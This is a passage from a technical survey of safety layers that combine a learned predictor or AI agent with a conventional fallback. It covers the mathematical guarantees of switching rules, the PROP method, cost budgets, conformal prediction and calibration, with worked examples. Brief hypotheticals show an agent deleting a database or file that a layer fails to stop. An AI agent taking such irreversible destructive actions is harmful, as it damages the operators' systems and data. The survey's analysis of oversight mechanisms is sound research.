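The combined cost is at most 9 times that of the cheaper algorithm, provided the optimum is at least 1. To see why, consider the start of round ℓ. The layer leaves an algorithm whose total is 2^(ℓ−1) and must reach the state of the other. At worst it retraces the first algorithm's moves to the common starting point and then repeats the second's moves. Retracing costs at most 2^(ℓ−1). Repeating the second algorithm's moves and then following it to its limit costs at most 2^ℓ. If the run ends in round L, and the algorithm followed in that round has a final total of C, the layer has paid at most

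2 · (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(L−1)) + C, which is less than 2 · 2^L + C

Once each algorithm has had a turn, there are two cases:

- The algorithm followed in round L is the cheaper one. Its total C is at least 2^(L−2), the limit at which the layer left it two rounds earlier. The ratio is at most 2 · 2^L / 2^(L−2) + 1 = 9.
- The other algorithm is cheaper. Its total is at least 2^(L−1), while C is at most 2^L. The ratio is at most 3 · 2^L / 2^(L−1) = 6.

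Suppose the follower's total for the whole run is 257, just above its limit of 256, and the fallback's is above 512. The layer leaves the follower at 256, follows the fallback up to 512 and then returns to the follower. The bound on the layer's total is 2,046 + 257 = 2,303, nearly 9 times the follower's 257. The search along a straight road uses the same doubling and has the same factor of 9.

The resulting guarantee for the layer is

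cost ≤ 9 · min{α, 1 + 4η/OPT} · OPT

For caching with 100 slots and the least-recently-used rule as fallback, this gives a consistency of 9 and a robustness of 900. The fallback's own ratio is 100, so the combination's guarantee is much better with a perfect predictor but much worse in the worst case. The guarantee is of no use in systems with five states or fewer, because a deterministic fallback's ratio of 2n − 1 is then at most 9, which matches or beats the combination's guarantee even with a perfect predictor. This includes the two-state safety layer, where the fallback's ratio would be 3.

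Lykouris and Vassilvitskii proved a similar result for caching with a different rule, which switches away from an algorithm when its total reaches twice the other's. The factor is again 9, of which 6 comes from following the algorithms and 3 from refilling the memory after switches. The threshold method also works for more than two algorithms if its limits grow more slowly, but its factor rises to 14.5 for three algorithms and to at most about 5.4m for m algorithms.

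### Switching at random

Randomisation removes most of this factor. Blum and Burch showed in 2000 how to keep a probability for each algorithm and lower it as the algorithm's simulated cost rises. The layer switches only as often as it must for its choices to match the changing probabilities. If D is the highest possible cost of a switch, the expected cost of combining m algorithms is at most

(1 + ε) · (cost of the cheapest) + O(D/ε) · ln m

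for any ε below 1/2 that the operator chooses. The notation O( ) hides a constant factor. With ε = 0.01, the layer's cost comes within 1% of the cheaper algorithm's in the long run, plus a one-off amount of the order of 100 switches. For caching with 100 slots and the best randomised fallback, the consistency is 1.01 and the robustness 5.24. But D is then 100, so the one-off amount is of the order of 10,000 misses, and the guarantee says little about short runs.

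Better combination methods cannot remove the dependence on η. *Online metric algorithms with untrusted predictions* proves that on some task systems every algorithm's ratio must grow in proportion to 1 + η/OPT, up to a constant factor, until it reaches the best ratio possible without predictions. In the deterministic version of the proof, the adversary repeatedly places a prohibitive penalty on the algorithm's current state, until the only state without a penalty is one the algorithm has not yet visited. Someone with hindsight would move to that state at the start and need no other moves.

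Caching is easier, because each request concerns only one item. The competitive ratio of the same paper's caching algorithm, Trust&Doubt, grows only with the logarithm of the error. The algorithm drops an item on the predictor's advice, but stops following such advice for the rest of the current interval if that item is requested. It then doubles the length of the next interval, so it uses the predictor less often after repeated mistakes.

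### The condition behind these results

Both switching methods require calculating the loss that the algorithm not being followed would have incurred. This is simple in caching because the requests don't depend on what the cache holds. A safety layer that overrides an agent can observe the fallback's loss, but it has to simulate the loss from the agent's action, and the simulation fails if actions change later events. The loss from switching must also be bounded. If the layer has allowed an irreversible action, it may be unable to reach the state the fallback would have been in.

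These conditions also apply to recent work. Coester and colleagues argue that recommended actions are fragile predictions, because a tiny change in the input can completely change which actions are optimal. Their predictor instead supplies a solution to the dual linear program, a set of numbers that gives a lower bound on the optimal cost. For metrical task systems, their algorithm's cost is at most OPT + η, where η is now the error in those numbers. This bound also has no cap, so they add one using the standard methods for combining algorithms.

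### Drop or trust blindly

In *Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance*, Dallot, Emek and colleagues (2026) propose a method that needs no simulated costs. They start from any algorithm that works without predictions. At each step, the predictor recommends an action, and the new algorithm takes it with following probability τ and otherwise acts as the original algorithm would. They call this "drop or trust blindly" because the algorithm follows or ignores each recommendation without checking whether it is good.

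The algorithm adopts a recommendation only if the original algorithm might have taken the same action. A deterministic fallback has only one possible action at each step, so a predictor could never change that action. Dallot and colleagues note that the original algorithm can be adjusted, with negligible loss, so that any legal action can be adopted.

For caching they apply the method to Marker. On a miss with a full memory, the rule drops the recommended item with probability τ, provided that item is in the memory and unmarked. Otherwise it drops a random unmarked item. To describe predictors between perfect and useless, they suppose that each recommendation is bad with probability β, decided by an independent coin toss. The ratio is then at most

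min{ 2/(τ(1 − β)), 2H_k/(1 − τβ), k }

plus a constant of 2k misses. Setting β = 0 gives the consistency and β = 1 the robustness. With 100 slots and τ = 1/2, the consistency is 2/(1/2) = 4. The robustness is 2 · 5.19/(1/2), or about 20.7. The table gives the bound for other values.

| Share of bad recommendations, β | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 0.25 | 10.6 | 5.3 | 3.0 |
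| 0.5 | 10.9 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| 0.75 | 11.2 | 16.0 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 20.7 | 100 |

The first term in the bound comes from counting useful drops. Suppose a phase has requests for C items that were not in the memory when the phase began. The memory must then have held C items that the phase never needs, and the misses stop once these are gone. A good recommendation is to drop one of these unneeded items. The rule adopts a good recommendation with probability τ(1 − β), so it needs 1/(τ(1 − β)) drops on average to remove each unneeded item. The optimal policy has at least C/2 misses per phase on average, which gives the ratio 2/(τ(1 − β)). For the second term, Dallot and colleagues prove that bad recommendations lengthen Marker's expected chains of drops by a factor of at most 1/(1 − τβ).

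This rule tosses a new coin at every drop, unlike rent-or-buy, where a single coin toss gave no robustness. The marks also limit the harm from a bad recommendation, since no phase can have more than k misses. A safety layer would need an equivalent limit on the actions it lets the predictor choose.

The analysis assumes that coin tosses decide which recommendations are bad, but a real predictor's errors often come in clusters. This assumption affects only the middle rows of the table, because the recommendations in the top and bottom rows are either all good or all bad. The content of the bad recommendations need not be random, since an oblivious adversary who knows all future requests can choose it.

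The guarantee also holds over every interval of time, which Dallot and colleagues call anytime competitiveness. It compares the algorithm's cost during the interval with the lowest cost achievable from the state in which the interval began. If a predictor is accurate for a month and then deteriorates, each period has its own bound, and an outside monitor could adjust τ when it detects the change. The guarantee is less useful for short intervals because of the additive constant. With 100 slots, τ = 1/2 and perfect recommendations, the bound is 4 · 20 + 200 = 280 misses when the optimum is 20. When the optimum is 20,000, the bound is 80,200 and the constant hardly matters.

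Dallot and colleagues acknowledge that their model was meant to avoid assumptions about the predictor but still makes one, the independent coin tosses. They also note that it counts bad recommendations without measuring how bad they are. They consider the model best suited to long sequences of decisions, and warn that it gives deceptively simple guarantees for one-off problems such as rent-or-buy.

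More specialised rules have better guarantees for caching. *Robustifying Learning-Augmented Caching Efficiently without Compromising 1-Consistency* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents Guard, which adds protection to a broad class of prediction-following caching algorithms. Guard keeps their consistency of 1, gives them a robustness of 2H_k + 2 and needs only constant extra work per request. The table compares the guarantees for 100 slots, leaving out additive constants.

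| Rule | Consistency | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Following the predictor only | 1 | no limit |
| Threshold switching, least-recently-used fallback | 9 | 900 |
| Random switching, ε = 0.01, best randomised fallback | 1.01 | 5.24 |
| Predictive Marker | 2 | 20.7 |
| Drop or trust blindly, τ = 1/2 | 4 | 20.7 |
| Guard | 1 | 12.4 |

These figures give little reason to choose "drop or trust blindly" for caching. But it applies to many other problems with hardly any change, whereas Guard, as Zhao and colleagues point out, relies on features specific to caching. In metrical task systems where all distances are equal, Dallot and colleagues prove a consistency of at most 2 + 2/τ and a robustness of at most 2 + 2H_n/(1 − τ). For 100 states and τ = 1/2, these bounds are 6 and 22.7.

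### Several predictors, one query per round

An operator may have several predictors, each suited to different conditions, but be unable to run all of them at every step. Coşa and Eliáš (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors*, study metrical task systems in which the algorithm can query only one predictor's current state per round. They measure regret, the algorithm's expected cost minus the cost of following the best single predictor.

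A predictor's cost includes the move from its previous state, so the algorithm must query the same predictor in two consecutive rounds to learn that cost. In caching, predictors' costs differ only because of these moves. An earlier model let each predictor report its own moving cost. Coşa and Eliáš avoid this because it relies on the reports being truthful.

Their algorithm usually follows one predictor, chosen according to a set of probabilities. Occasionally it picks another at random, queries it for long enough to learn its cost in one round, and uses that cost to update the probabilities. During this test, the algorithm starts from the last known state of the predictor it was following and makes the lowest-cost move available, rather than following the predictor under test. The test therefore cannot make the algorithm incur the cost of a very bad recommendation.

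The regret is at most of the order of OPT*^(2/3), where OPT* is the cost of the best predictor, and the number of predictors and the largest distance are treated as constants. Ignoring constant factors, this bound is 100 when the best predictor costs 1,000 and 10,000 when it costs 1,000,000, so it falls from 10% to 1% of that predictor's cost. Coşa and Eliáš also prove that no algorithm can do better in this setting, except possibly by logarithmic factors. If an algorithm could see every predictor at every step, it could reduce the regret to the order of the square root of OPT*, or 1,000 in the second case. These results assume that the algorithm sees the full cost of every state at each step, and that an oblivious adversary has fixed the inputs and all the predictors' recommendations in advance.

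Low regret does not guarantee robustness. If all the predictors learned from the same data and fail together, the algorithm can match the best of them and its cost can still be an unlimited multiple of the optimum. Coşa and Eliáš therefore suggest including a conventional algorithm with a proven ratio ρ among the options. As costs grow, the ratio of the combined algorithm then approaches ρ or less, and the algorithm still benefits from any predictor that does better.

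## Theorems for agents whose actions change their situation

A robot that takes a wrong turn, or an AI agent that deletes a file, faces different choices from then on. This makes switching rules hard to apply, because they require knowing the loss that the option not taken would have led to. Most theorems for such agents instead rely on limiting how far the layer can depart from the fallback, or how much loss it can risk before the fallback takes over.

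### States, actions and Q-values

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step the system is in a state x, and the layer executes an action u. The cost of the step and the probabilities of the possible next states depend on x and u. A policy assigns an action to every state.

The Q-value of an action is its expected cost over the rest of the run, if every later action is the best possible:

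Q(x, u) = cost of u now + expected value of the lowest Q in the next state

An action's Q-value is its immediate cost plus the future cost from the state it leads to. An action with an immediate cost of 1 and a future cost of 9 has a Q-value of 10. One with an immediate cost of 4 and a future cost of 2 has a Q-value of 6, so it is the better choice. Many learned agents estimate Q-values and take the action with the lowest estimate.

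When transitions are random, theorists often use the lowest expected cost of any policy as the benchmark instead of OPT. Someone who knew all the probabilities could achieve this expected cost without knowing the random outcomes in advance.

### Correcting for predicted disturbances

The first bounds of this kind for control came from Li, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions*. In linear quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus a disturbance z, and the cost is quadratic in the state and the action. Before the run starts, the predictor forecasts every disturbance. The fallback ignores the forecasts and takes the action −K · x, where K is a fixed matrix that would be optimal without disturbances. The blended controller adds part of a correction for the forecasts:

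u = −K · x + w · (correction for the predicted disturbances)

where w is the following weight. At w = 1 the controller is optimal if the forecasts are right.

A drone that has to hover over a point on a line gives a simple example. Let x be its distance from the point and u its own movement, so that the next x is x + u + z, where z is the push from the wind. If each step costs x² + u², then K is 0.618 and the full correction is

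−0.618 · (ẑ now + 0.38 · ẑ one step later + 0.15 · ẑ two steps later + …)

where ẑ is the forecast wind. If the true wind is always 1, the best response is to stay at the point and push back by 1, which costs 1 per step. The table shows the ratio of the controller's cost to that optimum over a long run.

| Forecast wind (true wind 1) | w = 0 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.62 | 1.65 | 1 |
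| 2 | 3.62 | 1 | 3.62 |
| −1 | 3.62 | 6.89 | 11.5 |
| −10 | 3.62 | 95.2 | 318 |

The general bound comes from splitting the controller's mistake into two parts. It corrects for w · ẑ when it should correct for z, and the difference is

z − w · ẑ = (1 − w) · z + w · (z − ẑ)

The first part is the share of the true disturbance that the controller ignores, and the second is the share of the prediction error that it adopts. The excess cost is quadratic in this difference, so it is at most twice the sum of what the two parts would cause separately. A similar argument using the size of the forecasts gives a second limit, and together they yield

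cost / OPT ≤ 1 + 2h · min{ w² · η/OPT + (1 − w)²/C, 1/C + w² · S/OPT }

Here h and C are constants of the system. The prediction error η is a sum of squares in which errors about the near future count more, and S measures the size of the forecasts in the same way. The second limit does not contain η, but it is a fixed cap only if S/OPT is bounded. For any w above zero, a predictor that makes large forecasts when the actual values are small can raise the ratio as far as the limit on forecast size allows.

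A simpler rule has better consistency and robustness. It follows the forecasts until their total error passes a threshold, then switches to the best controller that uses no forecasts. Its consistency is 1, and over long runs its robustness approaches the best possible without forecasts. But the proof requires the threshold to be arbitrarily small, so the rule stops using the forecasts after the slightest error. Li and colleagues regard this as a weakness of judging controllers only by consistency and robustness.

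Their preferred controller adjusts w as it goes. After each step it observes the true disturbance, calculates which fixed weight would have had the lowest cost so far, and uses that weight next. If the forecast wind is always 2, the weight settles at 0.5 and the ratio approaches 1. The bound becomes

cost / OPT ≤ 1 + 2h · η/(OPT + C · η) + a term for variation over time

The first two terms together stay below 1 + 2h/C for any error. The third term depends on how much the disturbances and forecasts change during the run. If the predictor is accurate for the first half and useless for the second, this term can grow with the length of the run, so the bound gives no fixed cap. The theorem also assumes that the calculated weight always lies between 0 and 1.

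*Learning-Augmented Control* (Li, 2025) removed the variation term and extended the approach to nonlinear systems with constraints. Its controller predicts several steps ahead and can learn from its errors only after those steps have passed. Zhao and colleagues point out that an error that becomes visible only after a decision cannot guide that decision. The extension also requires a set of safe states from which some permitted action keeps the system inside the set for every disturbance in a known range.

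In the 2021 model, an adversary may choose each disturbance after seeing the controller's action, so the model covers wind that responds to the drone. But OPT is the lowest cost achievable against the disturbances that actually occurred, calculated as if the wind would have been the same had the drone flown differently.

### When blending two good controllers fails

In the linear case, both controllers respond to the state in the same way and differ only in the correction, so blending cannot make the system unstable. A black-box policy, which the layer can query but not inspect, may respond to the state differently. Li, Yang and colleagues (2022) proved in *Equipping Black-Box Policies with Model-Based Advice for Stable Nonlinear Control* that blending can then make the system unstable. In systems with at least two state variables and full control over them, for almost any linear controller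 and any w strictly between 0 and 1, there is a second controller that is stable on its own but makes the blend unstable.

For example, consider a system in which two quantities, p and q, should both be zero. One controller turns (p, q) into (4q, 0) at each step, and the other turns it into (0, 4p). Either controller alone brings both quantities to zero in two steps. Averaging their actions turns (p, q) into (2q, 2p), which swaps the two quantities and doubles them at each step. After ten steps, each is 1,024 times its original size.

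The 2022 paper's remedy is to start with full weight on the learned policy and lower it by at least a fixed amount at each step, until the fallback has sole control or the system reaches its target. This guarantees stability if the unknown nonlinear part of the system is weak enough. However, the bound allows the state to grow by a constant factor at every step before the handover. If the learned policy doubles the distance from the target at each of ten steps, the fallback has to correct a distance about 1,000 times the original. The limit on the cost ratio applies only if the learned policy is always close to optimal, so the method guarantees stability but not robustness in the sense of a capped ratio.

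### Moving a limited distance from the fallback

Li, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Black-Box Advice*, proved bounds for a much wider class of MDPs with a method called PROP, short for projection pursuit. At each step:

1. The fallback and the predictor each recommend an action.
2. The layer measures the distance between the two recommendations.
3. It sets an allowed distance from the fallback's action.
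4. It executes the action closest to the predictor's recommendation within that distance.

In the basic version, the predictor supplies only its recommended action, and the allowed distance is w times the gap. With a gap of 4 and w = 0.25, the layer moves a distance of 1 from the fallback's action towards the predictor's. If D bounds the size of any action and ROB is the fallback's own worst ratio, then

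consistency = 1 + O((1 − w)D), robustness = ROB + O(wD)

This version amounts to blending the two actions, which can be unstable. PROP avoids instability because its actions have a maximum size and its fallback must damp disturbances. Each step pushes the system off the fallback's course by an amount of order wD, and the effects of each push die out. If no push exceeds 0.1, the effects of each add up to at most five times its size, and the cost changes by at most 2 per unit of distance, then the extra cost averages at most 1 per step. If the optimal policy costs 10 per step, the ratio rises by at most 0.1. The consistency bound has a similar explanation. Even with a perfect predictor, the layer leaves a share 1 − w of the gap between the fallback's action and the best action at every step, and this loss continues for as long as the layer runs.

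Li and colleagues also proved that the two bounds have the right order. The basic version of PROP cannot have both a consistency of 1 + o((1 − w)D) and a robustness of ROB + o(wD), where o(x) is a term of smaller order than x. The theorem covers only this procedure, so a different method that also sees only recommended actions might do better. The paper leaves the analysis of such methods to future work.

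Moving a limited distance makes sense for a steering angle but less sense for a command that either runs or does not. When there is a finite list of actions, the paper treats the probabilities of choosing each one as the action. If the agent would delete a database, the fallback would leave it alone, and w = 0.1, the layer deletes the database with 10% probability. The expected cost changes only slightly, but if the deletion happens, it does as much harm as it would without the layer.

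### Letting observed errors shrink the distance

The second version of PROP also sees the predictor's estimated Q-values, which it can check against what happens. After each step it calculates

δ = cost just paid + lowest estimated Q in the new state − earlier estimated Q

If the earlier estimate was 10, the layer has paid 2, and the lowest estimate in the new state is 9, then the agent is now on course to pay 11, and δ is 1. The allowed distance is

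R = max{0, gap − k · (sum of all δ so far)}

where k is a positive constant. With k = 0.5 and a gap of 4, the distance falls to 3.5 after this first surprise and reaches zero when the surprises add up to 8. From then on the layer takes the fallback's action whenever the gap is 4 or less. A run of lower-than-expected costs makes the sum smaller, so early good fortune can hide later errors for a while.

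For a suitable k, this version has a consistency of 1 and a robustness of ROB + o(1), where the o(1) term vanishes as the run gets longer. Over a long run, the layer therefore matches the best policy if the Q-values are exact, and otherwise its guarantee approaches that of the fallback alone. No fixed w in the basic version achieves both guarantees.

The bounds for both versions rest on three conditions:

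- **The fallback recovers from disturbances.** If it starts from two different situations, the difference between the resulting runs must fade quickly enough for its total over time to stay below a fixed limit. In a finite MDP, a policy qualifies if it can eventually get from any state to any other and does not cycle with a fixed period. Deleting the only copy of a file violates this condition.
- **Costs are smooth.** A small change in the state or action can change the cost only slightly. The estimated Q-values must also be smooth in the action. A sharp boundary, such as the edge of a cliff, breaks the condition.
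- **The error is the largest over all states and actions.** At each step, the theorem takes the worst gap between estimated and true Q-values anywhere, then adds these up over time. This is a demanding measure, but a small average error would permit large errors in the few states that an agent seeks out.

The third condition determines when the consistency guarantee applies. The robustness guarantee holds for any error, but still needs the other two conditions.

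### A cost budget with a permanent fallback

PROP's limit is a ratio, but an operator may want a fixed limit on expected harm. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, set a budget d on the total cost of an episode, a run that starts from a fresh initial state. Their layer lets an action through only if

cost so far + pessimistic estimate of (this action, then the fallback for the rest of the episode) < d

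Otherwise the fallback takes over and, in the version the proof covers, stays in control until the episode ends. The layer doesn't have to estimate what the agent will do later, because it can stop the agent at the next step. Here is an episode with a budget of 10.

| Step | Cost so far | Estimate for the action, then the fallback | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | allow |
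| 2 | 2 | 6.5 | 8.5 | allow |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 | allow |
| 4 | 6 | 4.5 | 10.5 | fallback for good |

An action passes the test only if the fallback could take over immediately afterwards and still finish within budget on average. So if an action passes at step 3, the fallback can still meet the budget on average at step 4. The same reasoning applies to filters based on a value function, which use a margin from failure instead of a budget.

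The guarantee limits the expected cost per episode, so a single episode can exceed the budget. It also discounts future costs, multiplying a cost t steps ahead by γᵗ for some γ below 1. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1,000 at step 500 counts as 6.6, so a policy certain to incur that cost and no other would be within a budget of 10. An operator worried about late harm would need a γ very close to 1 or a much smaller budget.

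Unlike the robustness bound for PROP, this guarantee requires the learned model to be what Wendl and colleagues call well-calibrated. For every state and action, the model gives a best guess of the next state and a margin of uncertainty. With probability at least 1 − δ (where δ is now a chance of failure), the true average next state must lie within a set multiple β of that margin from the best guess, for all states and actions and in all episodes at once. If the margin is too small in some region and the agent goes there, the estimate in the test may be too low and the guarantee no longer applies. The proof also assumes random noise of a known kind, smooth dynamics with known limits, and a fallback that meets the budget under every model considered plausible at the start.

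Finding the worst plausible model at every step would take too much computation, so the layer uses its best-guess model and adds a penalty for uncertainty to the cost of each step. The proof requires a large penalty. With γ = 0.99, four state variables and the remaining constants equal to 1, it is 297 per unit of uncertainty, so the penalty for an uncertainty of 0.04 at the first step would exceed a budget of 10. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues estimate uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, without a proof that these estimates are calibrated.

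The agent also learns from the layer by practising in a simulation that ends whenever the fallback would take over. The agent then receives a final reward equal to a cautious estimate of what the fallback would earn. This encourages it to stay within the budget when it can do better than the fallback. As more data reduce the model's uncertainty, the layer intervenes less, and the agent's average shortfall from the best safe policy approaches zero over many episodes. The proof relies on resetting the system between episodes. Wendl and colleagues leave open the case of an agent that learns during a single unbroken run.

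### A limit in every round

An expected cost within budget may be poor comfort to the operator of a datacentre that overheats once. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, therefore require a limit that holds in every round h of every episode, whatever chance does:

cost up to round h ≤ (1 + a) · (fallback's cost up to round h) + b · h

where the operator chooses a and b. With a = 0.1 and b = 0.5, if the fallback would have cost 100 over 20 rounds, the layer may cost at most 120. The comparison is with the fallback, not with the optimum.

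The layer cannot observe the fallback's cost, because the fallback would have passed through different states. It calculates a lower bound on that cost from the costs it has observed, how far its past actions departed from the fallback's, and known limits on how strongly an action can affect costs and later states. It then moves the learned policy's action only as far toward the fallback's as the remaining allowance requires. If the allowance grows by 0.5 per round and each unit of departure uses up 2, the layer can depart by 0.25 in the first round. If it follows the fallback exactly for the first three rounds, it can depart by 1 in the fourth.

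This guarantee does not depend on an accurate learned model. A poor model can reduce the reward but cannot break the limit. The operator must, however, know in advance how sensitive the system is. An overestimate only makes the layer more cautious, but an underestimate can invalidate the guarantee. The fallback must also limit the effects of past departures, as in PROP. Yang and colleagues argue that nobody could guarantee so strict a limit without some such knowledge of the system. When the best unrestricted policy is far from the fallback, the layer loses some reward in every episode, and more training cannot remove this loss.

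| Method | Quantity bounded | Benchmark | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROP with Q-values | expected cost over a long run | the best policy | The fallback recovers from disturbances. |
| Wendl and colleagues | expected discounted cost of each episode, with probability 1 − δ | a fixed budget | The model's uncertainty covers the truth everywhere. |
| Yang and colleagues | cost up to every round | the fallback | The operator knows how sensitive the system is. |

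For an agent that can cause irreversible harm, the last condition is hardest to meet when a tiny change of action can cause a disaster, which is also when the condition matters most. The system's sensitivity is then very high, and the layer allows almost no departure from the fallback.

### Planning for a set of possible environments

The methods so far correct a learned policy while it runs. Another approach is to choose a policy in advance that works in a range of environments. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the standard version. The planner considers all plausible transition probabilities, such as those consistent with past data, and looks for the policy with the highest worst-case return among them. This is computationally intractable for arbitrary sets of probabilities, but efficient methods exist for sets with a suitable structure.

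Planning only for the worst case can be needlessly cautious, and it may not determine which policy to use. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) notes that several policies can perform equally well in the worst case but differently under less adverse conditions. It proposes choosing among them by their performance under those conditions, which does not reduce worst-case performance.

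*Plan for the Worst With Advice* (2025) goes further by letting the planner give up some worst-case performance. The predictor supplies one set of transition probabilities as advice. Consistency now means performance if the advice is right, and robustness means performance in the worst plausible environment. Three hypothetical policies illustrate the tradeoff between the two.

| Policy | Return in the worst plausible environment | Return if the advice is right |
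|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 70 |
| B | 60 | 90 |
| C | 50 | 100 |

Policy B is better than A on one measure and no worse on the other, so A is not Pareto-optimal. B and C both are, meaning that neither can be improved on one measure without a loss on the other. The paper gives a method for finding Pareto-optimal policies and for selecting one by a max-min rule, which picks the policy whose lower score is highest, in this case B. Under standard assumptions about the set, the optimal policies need no randomness and no memory of earlier states.

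Robustness has a narrower meaning here than in PROP. The guarantee holds for any wrong advice, but only if the true environment belongs to the set. If the planner built the set from records of an agent that behaved differently, the true probabilities may lie outside it, and the worst-case figure of 60 is then not guaranteed.

Forecasts of several steps at once are harder to use. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) observe in *Reinforcement Learning with Imperfect Transition Predictions* that including such a forecast in the state makes the number of states grow exponentially. With ten possible states, a five-step forecast can take 100,000 forms, and a planner would need a suitable action for each of them in every state. They add that there are few theoretical tools for multi-step forecasts that contain errors.

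## Guarantees that rest on calibration or a measured error rate

In most of the theorems so far, the predictor supplies a number or an action without indicating how reliable it is. The operator in rent-or-buy therefore had to fix the trust parameter λ in advance. If each forecast comes with an accurate measure of its reliability, the operator can choose λ separately for each one and pay less on average. Other methods count the predictor's mistakes as they happen and adjust to them. Their limit on the error rate holds for any sequence of events, including one the agent has shaped.

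### A range with stated coverage

A forecast range has coverage 1 − δ if the true value falls inside it with probability at least 1 − δ. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Online Algorithms with Uncertainty-Quantified Predictions*, use such forecasts for rent-or-buy. They minimise the average ratio of cost to OPT under the worst probability distribution that the stated coverage allows. That distribution puts probability 1 − δ on the worst case in which the forecast is right, and δ on the worst case of all:

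average ratio = (1 − δ) · consistency + δ · robustness

The rule of Kumar and colleagues has consistency 1 + λ and robustness 1 + 1/λ, so this is smallest at λ = √(δ/(1 − δ)) if δ is at most 1/2. Sun and colleagues improve on that rule when the forecast is below B or only slightly above it. The table gives their choices for a single forecast length with 95% coverage and B = 100.

| Forecast | Day of purchase | Bound on average ratio | Worst ratio if the coverage is false |
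|---|---|---|---|
| under 100 days | 100 | 1.05 | 2 |
| 120 days | 120 | 1.25 | 2.2 |
| 300 days | 23 | 1.44 | 5.36 |

No deterministic rule has a better average guarantee, but the guarantee weakens if long forecasts are wrong more often than the stated 5%. For the forecast of 300 days, the bound rises by 0.041 for each percentage point above 5%. Once more than about 19% of such forecasts are wrong, the bound exceeds 2, the ratio achievable without a forecast. A stated coverage of 100% is riskier still, because it sets λ to zero and removes the cap.

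The theorem also requires 95% coverage among forecasts like the one received, not just over all forecasts. If one forecast in twenty is long, and every long forecast is wrong while all the others are right, overall coverage is 95% but coverage among long forecasts is zero.

### A calibrated probability

A predictor that outputs probabilities is calibrated if events happen as often as it forecasts:

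P(event | forecast = v) = v, for every v that the predictor uses

If a predictor is calibrated, an event occurs in 80% of the cases where the predictor forecasts it at 80%, for example. The maximum calibration error, α, is the largest gap between a forecast and the event's actual frequency in the cases given that forecast. A calibrated predictor can still be uninformative, for instance if it always forecasts the average frequency.

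Shen, Vitercik and Wikum (2025), in *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions*, let v be the probability that the danger lasts more than B days. With perfect calibration, their rule is:

buy on day B if v ≤ 0.8; otherwise buy on day B · √((1 − v)/v)

The average ratio is then at most 1 + min{v, 2√(v(1 − v))}, which never exceeds 1.8, and no deterministic rule guarantees a lower average ratio for every distribution. At v = 0.9 and B = 100, the operator buys on day 33 and the bound is 1.6. Sun and colleagues use the same formula for the purchase day when forecasts are long, with δ in place of 1 − v.

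A probability can be more useful than a range when the outcome is very uncertain. Suppose the danger lasts 300 days with probability 90% and 40 days with probability 10%. A 95% range must run from 40 to 300 days, and the rule of Sun and colleagues then buys on day 100, for an average ratio of 1.9. Using the calibrated forecast of 90% means buying on day 33, for an average ratio of 1.53. A range with 90% coverage would have led to the same purchase, but the operator would have had to know to choose that coverage.

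When α is above zero, Shen and colleagues add it to both the numerator and the denominator under the square root, which delays early purchases. The worst-case ratio is then at most 1 + √((1 + α)/α) for α below 1/3. This bound is 5.6 for α = 0.05 and 11 for α = 0.01, and it grows without limit as α approaches zero. An operator who wrongly believes the predictor is perfectly calibrated, and so sets α to zero, therefore has no worst-case protection. Setting α higher than the operator believes it to be restores some protection but worsens average performance.

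Shen and colleagues tested the rule on bicycle hire in New York, where a rider can pay by the minute or buy a day pass. It often had the lowest average ratio of the four rules they compared, which included Sun and colleagues' rule.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction produces ranges with known coverage from any predictor, however poor. Suppose an operator has 99 past forecasts of how long a danger would last, none of which was used to train the predictor. The operator ranks their errors by size, and the 95th smallest is 20 days. The range for the next forecast is then that forecast plus or minus 20 days. If the new error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100, it has a 95% chance of being among the smallest 95, and so of being at most 20 days.

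That condition follows from exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely. A safety layer's data are rarely exchangeable, because each state depends on the previous action. Changing the policy also breaks exchangeability. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) notes that a threshold computed from one policy's data is valid only for that policy, and its method adds a margin for the difference between policies before applying the threshold to the next one.

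Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, start with logged outcomes from a safe policy and want to deploy a bolder, untested one. If the new policy would take an action four times as often as the safe one, each logged case of that action counts four times in the estimate of the new policy's risk. Estimating the risk of many candidates and deploying the boldest that looks safe would favour candidates whose risk is underestimated by chance. Prinster and colleagues instead cap the ratio of the new policy's action probabilities to the safe policy's at a number β. They start β at the safe end and raise it only while every value tried so far keeps a cautious estimate of risk within the tolerance.

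The expected loss of the resulting policy stays within the tolerance even with limited data, provided the calibration meets certain stability conditions. No finite β allows an action that the safe policy never takes. The guarantee also assumes a stationary environment, in which the same action in the same context is as likely to cause harm as before.

### Adjusting the range after each miss

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped exchangeability altogether. Their method has a target miss rate α and a working level αₜ, which sets the width of the range at step t. A lower level makes the range wider. After each step the level changes by

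αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + s · (α − errₜ)

where s is the step size, and errₜ is 1 if the outcome fell outside the range and 0 otherwise. With a 5% target and s = 0.01, a miss lowers the level by 0.0095 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so it takes 19 hits to offset one miss.

The level can never go far below 0 or above 1. Below 0 the range includes every possible outcome, so the next step cannot be a miss and the level rises. Above 1 the range is empty, so the next step is a miss and the level falls. Adding up all the changes over T steps then gives

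|share of misses − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + s) / (T · s)

With α₁ = 0.05, the deviation over 10,000 steps is at most (0.95 + 0.01)/(10,000 · 0.01) = 0.0096, so the miss rate is between 4.04% and 5.96%. Over 1,000 steps it could be as high as 14.6%, and over 100 steps the bound doesn't rule out any miss rate.

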